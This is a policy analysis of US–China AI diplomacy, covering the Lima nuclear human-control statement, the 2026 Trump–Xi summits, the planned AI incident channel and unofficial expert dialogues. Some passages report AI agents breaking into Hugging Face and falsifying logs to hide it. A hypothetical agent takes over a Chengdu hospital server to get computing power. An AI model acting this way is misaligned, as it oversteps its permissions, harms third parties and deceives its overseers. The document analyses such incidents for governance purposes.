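On 24 June Chhabra said that China had not agreed to the principle "to date". The Washington Times reported that Beijing had rejected it in Geneva, a stronger claim than Chhabra made in the words it quoted. The same day, experts from the five recognised nuclear powers met online. *P5 Experts Roundtable*, a summary from the Swiss security policy centre GCSP, records that the five had failed to agree even on a general declaration of human responsibility for nuclear use. In September China declined to endorse a Seoul conference document that included a similar principle.

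On 16 November, Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the same words in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). Neither sentence mentions AI, though both appear in passages about it. Xinhua, the state news agency, was more explicit, writing in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) of human control "instead of AI".

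The White House added that both leaders wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". A Chinese spokesperson's overview has an equivalent line, but the ministry's main account does not.

The presidents published these words in separate summaries of their meeting and signed no joint text. Pranay Vaddi, then the NSC's senior director for arms control, counts the shared sentence as a win but says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he "wouldn't call it an agreement."

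It is unclear why China changed its position between June and November. When reporters asked Sullivan about this in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he said only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did. He also said that Biden had defended the chip controls to Xi that day, so China does not seem to have won a concession on them. Perhaps Beijing decided that it had little to lose by agreeing, as Gewirtz thinks it had decided about the agenda.

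### What human control covers

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the system through which a leader learns of an attack, decides what to do and directs the forces. Satellites and radars collect warning data, analysts interpret it, and advisers set out options. If the leader decides to strike, the crews must receive the order, confirm that it is genuine and carry it out. AI could help at every stage. Vaddi mentions faster detection of incoming missiles, recommendations about targets, and tracking what earlier strikes have destroyed.

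The 2022 American promise covers much of this chain. It requires a person to take part in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence mentions only the decision.

Suppose satellites pick up what looks like a missile launch. One AI system judges that it is an attack, another ranks the possible responses, and the president has six minutes to choose. The president accepts the top recommendation, and autonomous weapons find the targets. A human made the decision, so on a literal reading nobody has broken the Lima statement, even if the warning was false and the president had no time to question it. Under the American text of 2022, people should also have taken part in judging the warning and carrying out the order.

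Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, reads the Lima statement more generously, as barring AI from replacing human judgment in authorising or executing a launch. The published sentence does not clearly go that far, and it does not define "control", set a minimum time for a decision, or deal with cyberattacks on warning systems. Many of the experts at the June meeting of the five powers thought shrinking decision time was the main danger of AI in nuclear systems.

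Some of the omissions were deliberate. Chris McGuire, who worked on the American policy at the White House, calls a ban on AI throughout NC3 "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to improve early warning. According to AI Safety in China, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban is unrealistic and would prefer that the two countries agree on detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks.

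### Did either country change its practice?

American pressure came before a change in China's stated position. Beijing had not accepted the principle in June but did in November. However, Washington had asked China to match the American declaration, and China agreed to something narrower.

The 2024 statement was shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues. There is no public evidence that either country changed how it runs its nuclear forces. The United States already required human involvement, and even that commitment had meant little change. McGuire recalls that when he proposed it in 2021, Defense Department officials found the idea odd because they could not see why anyone would do otherwise. How China would use AI in nuclear command is not publicly known. Sullivan said in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI.

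The United States has maintained the commitment. In 2026 a Pentagon spokesperson said that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Vaddi says that Congress has gone further than the Lima text by referring to positive human actions in carrying out such decisions. However, these steps continue the 2022 policy, and Xi had no obvious influence on them.

China has not publicly withdrawn its promise, but its forces are preparing to react faster. According to the Arms Control Association, Beijing says it is improving early warning, command and control, and rapid response. The Pentagon claims that China is also working to be able to launch a counterstrike before an enemy's first missiles detonate. China has not confirmed this. If the claim is true, Chinese leaders would have only minutes to judge a warning, and more reason to use AI to help them. Neither the faster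 reactions nor this use of AI would breach the Lima statement.

The statement also asked nothing of AI developers. It did not require OpenAI or Alibaba to run another test or hold back a model.

### What the statement was worth

Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, defends the statement as a precedent. He admits that it looks like diplomatic low-hanging fruit but says that with Beijing "there is no such thing", since Chinese officials distrust American proposals to reduce risk. China also had to differ publicly with its partner Russia, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. The statement took more than a year to negotiate. Sullivan thinks it showed that the two countries could manage a risk together while competing.

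Sullivan helped negotiate the statement, so he has an interest in its reputation, but the failures of that summer support him. Beijing joined Biden in affirming a principle that it had declined to endorse at Seoul and that the five nuclear powers had failed to agree on. McGuire, too, stresses how rarely China says anything about nuclear policy. The rule also bound the Americans, as the nuclear test ban had.

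The Lima sentence set a precedent, but for a long time nobody built on it. In May 2026 CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) was still urging the two governments to have experts define human control in concrete terms. The governments returned to military decisions in a statement later that year. The Lima sentence may have made that easier, but it is weak evidence that China would accept a limit that required it to give something up.

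### Why no second round followed until 2026

Biden's officials did not hold a second round in their remaining eight months in office after Geneva. The first had given neither side much reason to hurry. A week after it, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that talks on AI could not be fully separated from the wider relationship, and China had already protested on the record against American restrictions. The presidential election then made any new American commitment uncertain. When a reporter in Lima asked whether Donald Trump would carry out the nuclear understanding, Sullivan said he had no assurances.

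After January 2025 the main obstacle was in Washington. Sullivan says he urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they were not interested. Gewirtz recalls Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials mocking the idea of AI safety. Both men served Biden and may judge his successor harshly, but later events fit their account. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, it was China that raised AI as an area for cooperation, according to CNAS. The two leaders did not discuss it in depth, and no further talks followed.

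Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software, changed minds in the Trump administration in the spring of 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported alarm about it in both Washington and Beijing. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that he had heard conflicting accounts from the Chinese bureaucracy but thought the Americans were the ones pushing for talks. Beijing was nonetheless better prepared for them than in 2024. Singer points to new tests for extreme risks at Shanghai AI Lab. Center says more Chinese researchers now take such risks seriously and that having several capable models has made China more confident.

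That May, however, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on AI governance. Gewirtz and Sullivan both say the White House changed its mind because of what an American company's model could do, and neither credits Chinese pressure.

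## The Trump–Xi summits of 2026 and the AI incident channel

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Beijing they agreed to start government talks on AI. In Washington they agreed on a standing dialogue and an incident channel through which each government would warn the other of serious AI incidents. After Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. The American and Chinese accounts of these results do not fully match, and Bessent's claim has the least support on the Chinese side.

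### Why the two governments started talking again

When Trump went to Beijing, the US and Chinese governments had not held official talks on AI since Geneva two years earlier. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called this gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents involved frontier systems.

Anthropic's Mythos had changed minds in the White House that spring. Just before the Beijing summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security weaknesses that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. Bessent had already warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. If Chinese models caught up, an American lead would not protect the banks for long, so Washington had a reason to talk to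 Beijing even without trusting it. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* reported that White House officials considered a "channel of communication" with China essential because of models like Mythos.

Over the summer, accidents became a concern as well as misuse. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. White House officials had already been discussing a channel in May, but these incidents made its purpose clearer. Chinese scholars had a similar concern. A Tsinghua University expert quoted in AI Safety in China warned that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and the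 university's Center for International Security and Strategy made the same point about AI-enabled cyber incidents.

### Beijing, May

Bessent gave the American account of the May agreement on CNBC. "The two AI superpowers are going to start talking," he said, as quoted by the news site Domino Theory. He said they would set up a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from "nonstate actors", which would include criminals and terrorists.

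The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May, in answer to a question at a press briefing. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on it. He said the two countries should work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance, for the good of the international community.

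Guo did not mention a protocol or non-state actors. Taken literally, Bessent's aim would be awkward for Beijing, because a Chinese company that publishes a model's weights makes them available to everyone, including criminals. Guo did not commit China to anything on that subject.

Before the summit, China also proposed that Bessent and Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister, lead the talks, a source briefed on the Chinese approach told Republic World. Expectations were low because neither ministry specialises in AI. The Chinese delegation in Geneva had also been led by someone who did not run AI policy, in that case a diplomat. However, the finance officials on both sides were already meeting regularly about tariffs, so the AI talks would not need a new diplomatic opening each time.

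### Washington, September

*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026), citing China's commerce ministry, reported that the first session of the AI dialogue took place during the two countries' eighth round of economic and trade consultations, held in the United States shortly before Xi's state visit of 23–25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Bessent focused on creating the incident channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit.

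Biden's officials had tried to keep AI safety apart from trade and chips, but Chinese officials in Geneva had refused to treat it separately. Under the new arrangement, one set of officials can discuss all of these subjects, which makes a bargain easier but also means a quarrel over tariffs could stop the AI talks.

The two governments published their accounts of the summit within a day of each other, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both. According to the White House's account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two governments had set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Officials in the dialogue would discuss the technology's potential and risks, and would next meet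 "by November 2026".

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) has almost the same sentences, but uses the terms "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents" and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". The Chinese-language version, CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), also uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. The texts are otherwise so similar that officials must have settled most of the wording together. That makes the September agreement the best documented of the three.

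The dispute over the name is mostly harmless, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general and both names cover the same systems. But other people use the term for machines far more capable than humans, as Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, did in an essay that November. The channel's rules should therefore state that incidents with ordinary models count.

The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Chinese officials kept writing "AI". On this small point, the White House claimed more agreement than Beijing's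 statements support.

Neither text contains any requests or requirements for AI developers. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Chris McGuire, the former White House official who worked on the American nuclear policy, thought these limited results might already be close to the most US–China relations would allow. He still saw some value in the dialogue as a way for both governments to understand the risks and build confidence.

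### Shenzhen, November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said in the interview that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

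A rule that humans must take part in any military decision would bar a drone from choosing its own target, while a rule that covers only the launch of major operations could let a general approve an offensive and leave every later choice of target to software. Bessent did not define "major" or say what a person must do to count as involved. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

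The Chinese account is more general. Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays Xinhua's report. The account does not mention military decisions or say that Trump agreed. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement.

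The Chinese account is consistent with Bessent's, since AI that always remains under human control would remain so in war. The two presidents probably discussed the subject, given that Bessent had just come back from the meeting and Beijing had accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons in Lima. In Lima, however, both governments published the same words, which each could later quote to the other. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons, but the only specific version comes from one American official, who was also presenting it as a major achievement of Trump's trip.

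A clear rule would matter to both armed forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. Without defined limits, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. An officer who has only seconds to approve a recommendation may have little control over the decision.

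Trump made a broader claim on 20 November, telling reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. In Shenzhen that week he had promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He may see no conflict, since a deal between two governments is not a global rule. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported that he also said, "Whoever wins SI wins." He seems unlikely to accept a guardrail that would slow American companies down.

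Trump and Xi also issued a declaration with Russian President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. According to Global Times, the three leaders repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Its report does not mention an AI commitment in the declaration.

### How an incident channel would work

Some commentators have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Most of the work involved in using it would happen before anyone made a call. A company would have to detect the incident and report it to its own government. Officials would have to decide whether it was serious enough to pass on, and a particular office would have to send the message. Somebody in the other capital would then have to read it, believe it and reply.

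Suppose an American company leaves an AI agent working overnight on a large software task. The agent looks for more computing power, finds a poorly protected server and takes it over. The server belongs to a hospital in Chengdu, in western China, and holds admissions records and test results. By morning the system is down, doctors are working on paper, and ambulances are taking patients to other hospitals.

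The company first has to notice what its agent has done, which can take time because the agent may hide it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. Their attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In the example, the hospital would almost certainly notice first. Its technicians would see traffic from American addresses, and the Chinese police would have no way to tell an accident from an operation by American intelligence. The channel therefore has to allow questions as well as warnings, so that Beijing can ask Washington whether it knows anything about the intrusion.

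Once the company knows, it has to tell its government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require the main AI companies to report serious incidents. Both countries have parts of such a system. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office, normally within 15 days. But the state's rule counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Chengdu intrusion might not qualify if no patient was harmed. The state office also has no channel to Beijing. At the federal level, American companies have mostly disclosed such incidents voluntarily.

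Since November 2025, China has required computer network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. In the example, the rule would cover the hospital as the victim. If a Chinese company's agent had entered a hospital in Ohio instead, the rule might not help, because it mainly covers damage to the reporting operator's own network.

Officials would then have to decide whether the incident passes the threshold, and experts disagree about where that should be. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, and gives the example of an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. In the Chengdu case, Triolo's trigger would require a warning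 as soon as the company learned that the agent had entered the server, while Chan's would require one only after the hospital's systems had failed, when it would do less good.

A low threshold has drawbacks too. Agents may often stray into foreign computers, and an office that receives forty trivial notices a week will be slow to spot the serious one. A rival also learns something from each notice about what American or Chinese models can do and how their developers lose control of them. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would sort incidents by consequence as well as by cause. She separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says both leaders should quickly be told of any incident that affects nuclear command or similarly critical systems.

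Neither government has publicly named the office that would send the message. Triolo thinks it would need its own technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Treasury and commerce officials have run the talks so far, but during an incident the Chinese would need someone who can read a server log and is available at any hour.

A useful message about Chengdu would name the hospital's server, give the times when the agent entered and when the company stopped it, and list the accounts the agent created and the files it changed, so the hospital could clean its system. It would also state that the US government had not directed the intrusion. Beijing would have good reason to doubt this, because a government whose spies had just been caught could blame a runaway agent. The company could support the American account by handing over its logs, but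 the logs might reveal its methods or expose it to lawsuits. Triolo says how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

Besides acknowledging receipt, the Chinese office would need to say whether the agent was still active, ask for whatever the hospital needed, and tell its own security services that there might be an innocent explanation. Otherwise those services might retaliate while the technicians were still comparing logs.

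Of all this, only companies' own monitoring, some partial reporting rules and the presidents' agreement that there should be a channel are known to exist. In September Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details would be settled in the following days. Neither government is known to have published a threshold, a contact office or a message format since then, and it remains unconfirmed whether the channel is working.

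### The call that China declined in 2023

The two countries already have a telephone line between their defence ministries, which they agreed to set up in 2008. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Washington said the balloon was for spying, and Beijing said it was a civilian airship blown off course. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined. Its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

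China's reason for declining the US call during the balloon incident was political, so better equipment would not have helped. American officials tend to think a crisis line is most useful when relations are at their worst. Chinese officials have often treated contact between the two militaries as dependent on good relations, and they suspect that crisis lines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China. Triolo thinks an AI incident channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but the balloon incident is a reason to doubt that.

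The comparison is not exact, because Austin was calling to explain an American use of force, and Wei could learn little from him that would help China. In the Chengdu example, China would have more reason to answer, since the hospital could not be sure of removing the agent without information from the United States. But the United States might be slower to call, because it would be admitting that an American company had caused the damage.

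Regular use is probably the best protection against both problems. If technicians in the two offices exchange a test message every week and routinely report small incidents, neither office has to ask a minister's permission to answer a serious one. This favors a fairly low reporting threshold, at least at first, despite the extra notices. The two sides could also hold joint or parallel exercises based on AI accidents, as the Tsinghua expert in AI Safety in China recommends. These would show each government how long its own companies take to report.

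The two militaries may also repair their own communication line. In September they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua. Xinhua lists this separately from the AI channel and does not say which line officials should use if an AI incident involves weapons.

### The November round and the Miami meeting

The dialogue's next round was due in November, but it is unclear whether it took place. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. VOA had reported that officials expected to hold the round around or during the summit. The two presidents talked about AI in Shenzhen, but published accounts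 of their meeting do not describe a separate session of the dialogue, name its participants or report any exchange of testing methods.

The same two governments also created a new Board of Trade to manage tariff cuts. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the board first met by video on 13 November, and that China's commerce ministry announced the meeting on 19 November and said an agricultural working group would meet soon. No similar announcement about the AI dialogue has come to light. Officials may have met privately, or combined the AI session with other business as they did in September, so the available evidence doesn't establish whether they kept the date.

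Even a successful round might have produced modest results. Sam Bresnick of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, told VOA that the most realistic goal was to start discussing how each country sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do at home to reduce them. An exchange about testing would be more useful if engineers from the companies or the testing institutes took part, and the list of participants would be the quickest way to tell whether the two sides had learned from Geneva.

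Trump and Xi are likely to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Published plans do not include a specific decision on AI. Trade may take up most of the meeting, because the truce expires on 10 January 2027 and Beijing has objected to the chip rules that Washington issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Agreeing in Miami to name the two offices and send a first test message would require little of either president, and outsiders could then say for the first time that the channel exists.

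## Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts

American and Chinese officials held no formal talks on AI between the Geneva meeting of May 2024 and the Beijing summit two years later, but scientists, scholars and former officials from the two countries kept meeting. Kimmel cites Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, which counted 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West. These talks can change what developers do only if officials or companies take up what the participants propose.

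### The main series

The best known of these talks are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, a United Nations agency, dates it to 18–20 October 2023. Participants have signed a joint statement at each of the five meetings so far. The sources for this are the organisers' record, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, and, for the London meeting, Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

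| Meeting | Main proposals | Signatories include |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Developers should spend a third of their AI research budget on safety | The four conveners; Max Tegmark (MIT) |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Five red lines for AI development | Geoffrey Hinton; Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Developers should show their own authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines; states should prepare jointly for emergencies | Tang Jie (Zhipu AI); Sam Bowman (Anthropic) |
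| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Compulsory safety evaluations; red lines that outsiders can verify | Bowman; Zhu Yibo (StepFun); Wei Kai (CAICT, a Chinese state research institute) |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | A legal compact on when developers must test a model and delay its release | The four conveners |

The Beijing red lines are the most specific of these proposals. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives them roughly as follows:

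- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless a person explicitly approves and helps.
- No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- No AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- No AI system should be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

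The scientists wanted penalties to back this up. Governments would register models and training runs above a certain size, and a country would lose access to global markets unless its rules passed an international audit.

By the London meeting, their emphasis had shifted to criminals and terrorists. They warned that within a year non-state groups with minimal capacity would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. They mentioned loss of control over AI as a later danger.

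The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a separate series of talks on AI and national security since October 2019. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 rounds in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, leads the American team, according to Brookings (2025). The Chinese team includes retired officers and a few people who prefer not to be identified.

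Much of the experts' work is on vocabulary. Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) records that the Chinese experts proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and that the two sides reached a joint interpretation of 25. Shared definitions matter because, as Kimmel points out, one government may use "controllable" to mean that AI is safe for its users, and the other to mean that foreigners cannot interfere with it.

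Other series of talks are mainly about commerce. The eighth round of one such series, which also covers semiconductors, produced the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

### Did the scholars produce the nuclear statement?

Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* says the talks with Tsinghua produced agreements on the importance of human control over nuclear decisions. Biden and Xi affirmed that principle in Lima in November 2024, so it is the best candidate for a proposal that moved from unofficial talks into official text.

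The idea probably did not start with the scholars, though, because the United States had already promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control in 2022, while Kahl was still at the Pentagon. The scholars could have taken the idea to Beijing, and Kahl was well placed to explain it. But Tsinghua CISS's April 2024 list of results from the first nine rounds does not include human control of nuclear weapons. Either the two teams agreed on it later that year, or they had agreed earlier and Tsinghua left it out.

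The American delegation in Geneva had also made the request directly to Chinese officials, who had still not accepted it in late June. No public account identifies who in Beijing changed the position between then and November, or links the change to advice from a scholar. The unofficial talks may have made the principle more familiar to Chinese officials, but nobody has shown that the talks sped up the agreement or broadened it.

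### Red lines on self-replication and loss of control

The influence of the red lines is easier to trace at first because the scientists presented them in person to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the developer 01.AI, on the second day of the Beijing meeting. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, published by a research group whose founder signed the statement, reported that the officials were enthusiastic. Two months later Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, urged governments at their AI summit in Seoul to build consensus on red lines. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025).

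Official Chinese texts now contain similar worries. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes TC260, the Chinese standards committee, describing a trend towards "recursive self-improvement" in AI. In July 2026 Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control.

However, governments had voiced this concern before the scientists met in Beijing. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the United States, China and other signatories warned of "unintended issues of control" (*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, 2024). The scientists had published their first statement only the day before the Bletchley summit opened, too late to have much influence on a text that so many governments had to agree on.

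No known agreement between Trump and Xi turns the scientists' concerns into prohibitions. If a developer found in a test that its model could copy itself to another server without permission, the model would have crossed the scientists' first red line, but the developer would not have violated anything the two leaders are known to have agreed. The phrase "always under human control" does not specify what an engineer should test for or when to stop.

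There is even less evidence that the dialogues changed what companies do. Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance signed a statement that asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety, but there is no public sign that either company adopted the figure. The dialogues are more likely to have influenced Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped to host the 2025 meeting and has built its own tests for extreme risks. According to Singer, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the results similar to his company's. The laboratory's researchers may have learned something from the dialogues, but China was investing more in AI safety anyway. The laboratory is also a research institute, so its tests do not decide what Alibaba or DeepSeek releases.

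The London statement has a closer match in official policy. The scientists asked the United States and China in particular to cooperate against cyber and biological misuse by non-state actors, and a month later Bessent announced talks on keeping advanced models away from such groups. However, Anthropic's Mythos had just alarmed both the scientists and the White House, which is enough to explain the overlap even if neither influenced the other. Bessent also did not mention a legal compact or delayed releases.

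### What Chinese scholars want from the official talks

Several members of the Tsinghua team have published agendas for the government dialogue. Xiao, the Tsinghua center's deputy director, would start with misuse by non-state actors. She suggests that the two governments could name categories of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. She also wants emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and a technical working group on testing, incident reporting and release practices. She thinks the two sides may find it easiest to show goodwill on child protection and employment. Because she sees the main obstacles as political, she thinks neither government should announce new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting.

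In an essay for Xiao and colleagues, her colleague Sun Chenghao proposes building on the nuclear statement. The two countries would bring in Britain, France and Russia, and break nuclear systems down into separate steps to find out where AI is most dangerous. The countries might later extend human control to other strategic weapons, but he would first have the question discussed in unofficial talks. He advises against rushing into substantive talks between the two militaries.

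Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is more guarded. According to AI Safety in China, she supports exchanges on incidents, evaluation methods and nuclear red lines, but says China would not accept a framework that the United States defines alone. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models. Her position could conflict with the London statement, which Yao and Zhang helped to launch and which favours delaying some open-weight releases. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by researchers at her Fudan centre, treats chip controls as the most easily verified test of each side's sincerity. Singer, however, thinks Washington should reject any deal that trades chips for safety.

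Liu Chong, another member of the Tsinghua team, directs the international security institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a leading foreign policy think tank. Before the Beijing summit, CICIR published an essay that took the broadest view of the danger, though it may not reflect Liu's own priorities. The essay warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world to an effective system of governance.

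One of these proposals has since become official policy, at least on paper. In May 2026, Xiao called for a way to communicate about AI incidents, and Trump and Xi agreed to an incident channel that September. But White House officials were already discussing such a channel in May, so the idea may not have come from her, though her proposal may have helped prepare Chinese opinion for it.

### Kimmel's survey

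Kimmel asked thirteen people what a government dialogue on AI safety could achieve. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six were involved in unofficial talks on AI safety. Each person rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for both feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress, and value in reducing serious risks. Some of the topics came from *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025).

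Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation on these topics would be valuable, but they differed on whether it could happen. Only two topics scored above 50 per cent for feasibility among the former officials: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software. The participants in unofficial talks were more optimistic on almost every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

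When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics came out ahead:

- reducing the risk that current or near-future models help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- renewed discussion of nuclear risk

He recommends starting with the first three, because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests mostly coincide.

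With so few respondents, small differences mean little. If one of the seven officials had answered 5 instead of 1, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.6 of a point, enough to lift a topic from 2.5 to just above the middle of the scale. Kimmel found the officials through his professional contacts, and the others through contacts and referrals, so neither group represents a wider population. The gap between the groups is more believable than the ranking because it appeared on nearly every topic, but it doesn't show which group is right. The former officials have watched many talks with China fail, but some may be basing their views on a time when the Chinese government took extreme AI risks less seriously than it does now. The people in the other group give their time to unofficial talks, so they presumably believe that talking helps.

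### Who is listening?

A common criticism of unofficial talks is that the participants are already convinced and cannot bind anyone. The way organisers run the talks gives some grounds for this criticism. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide from a Washington think tank, advises organisers to encourage joint truth-seeking rather than negotiation and to look for areas where participants can agree. This probably improves the meetings, but agreement reached this way is weak evidence of what a suspicious official would accept. Xu Yanzi and Sun Chenghao complained in China-US Focus in June 2024 that most participants in such talks on AI were foreign policy and military specialists, with few technical experts or people from industry. IDAIS includes more of both groups than the talks they described.

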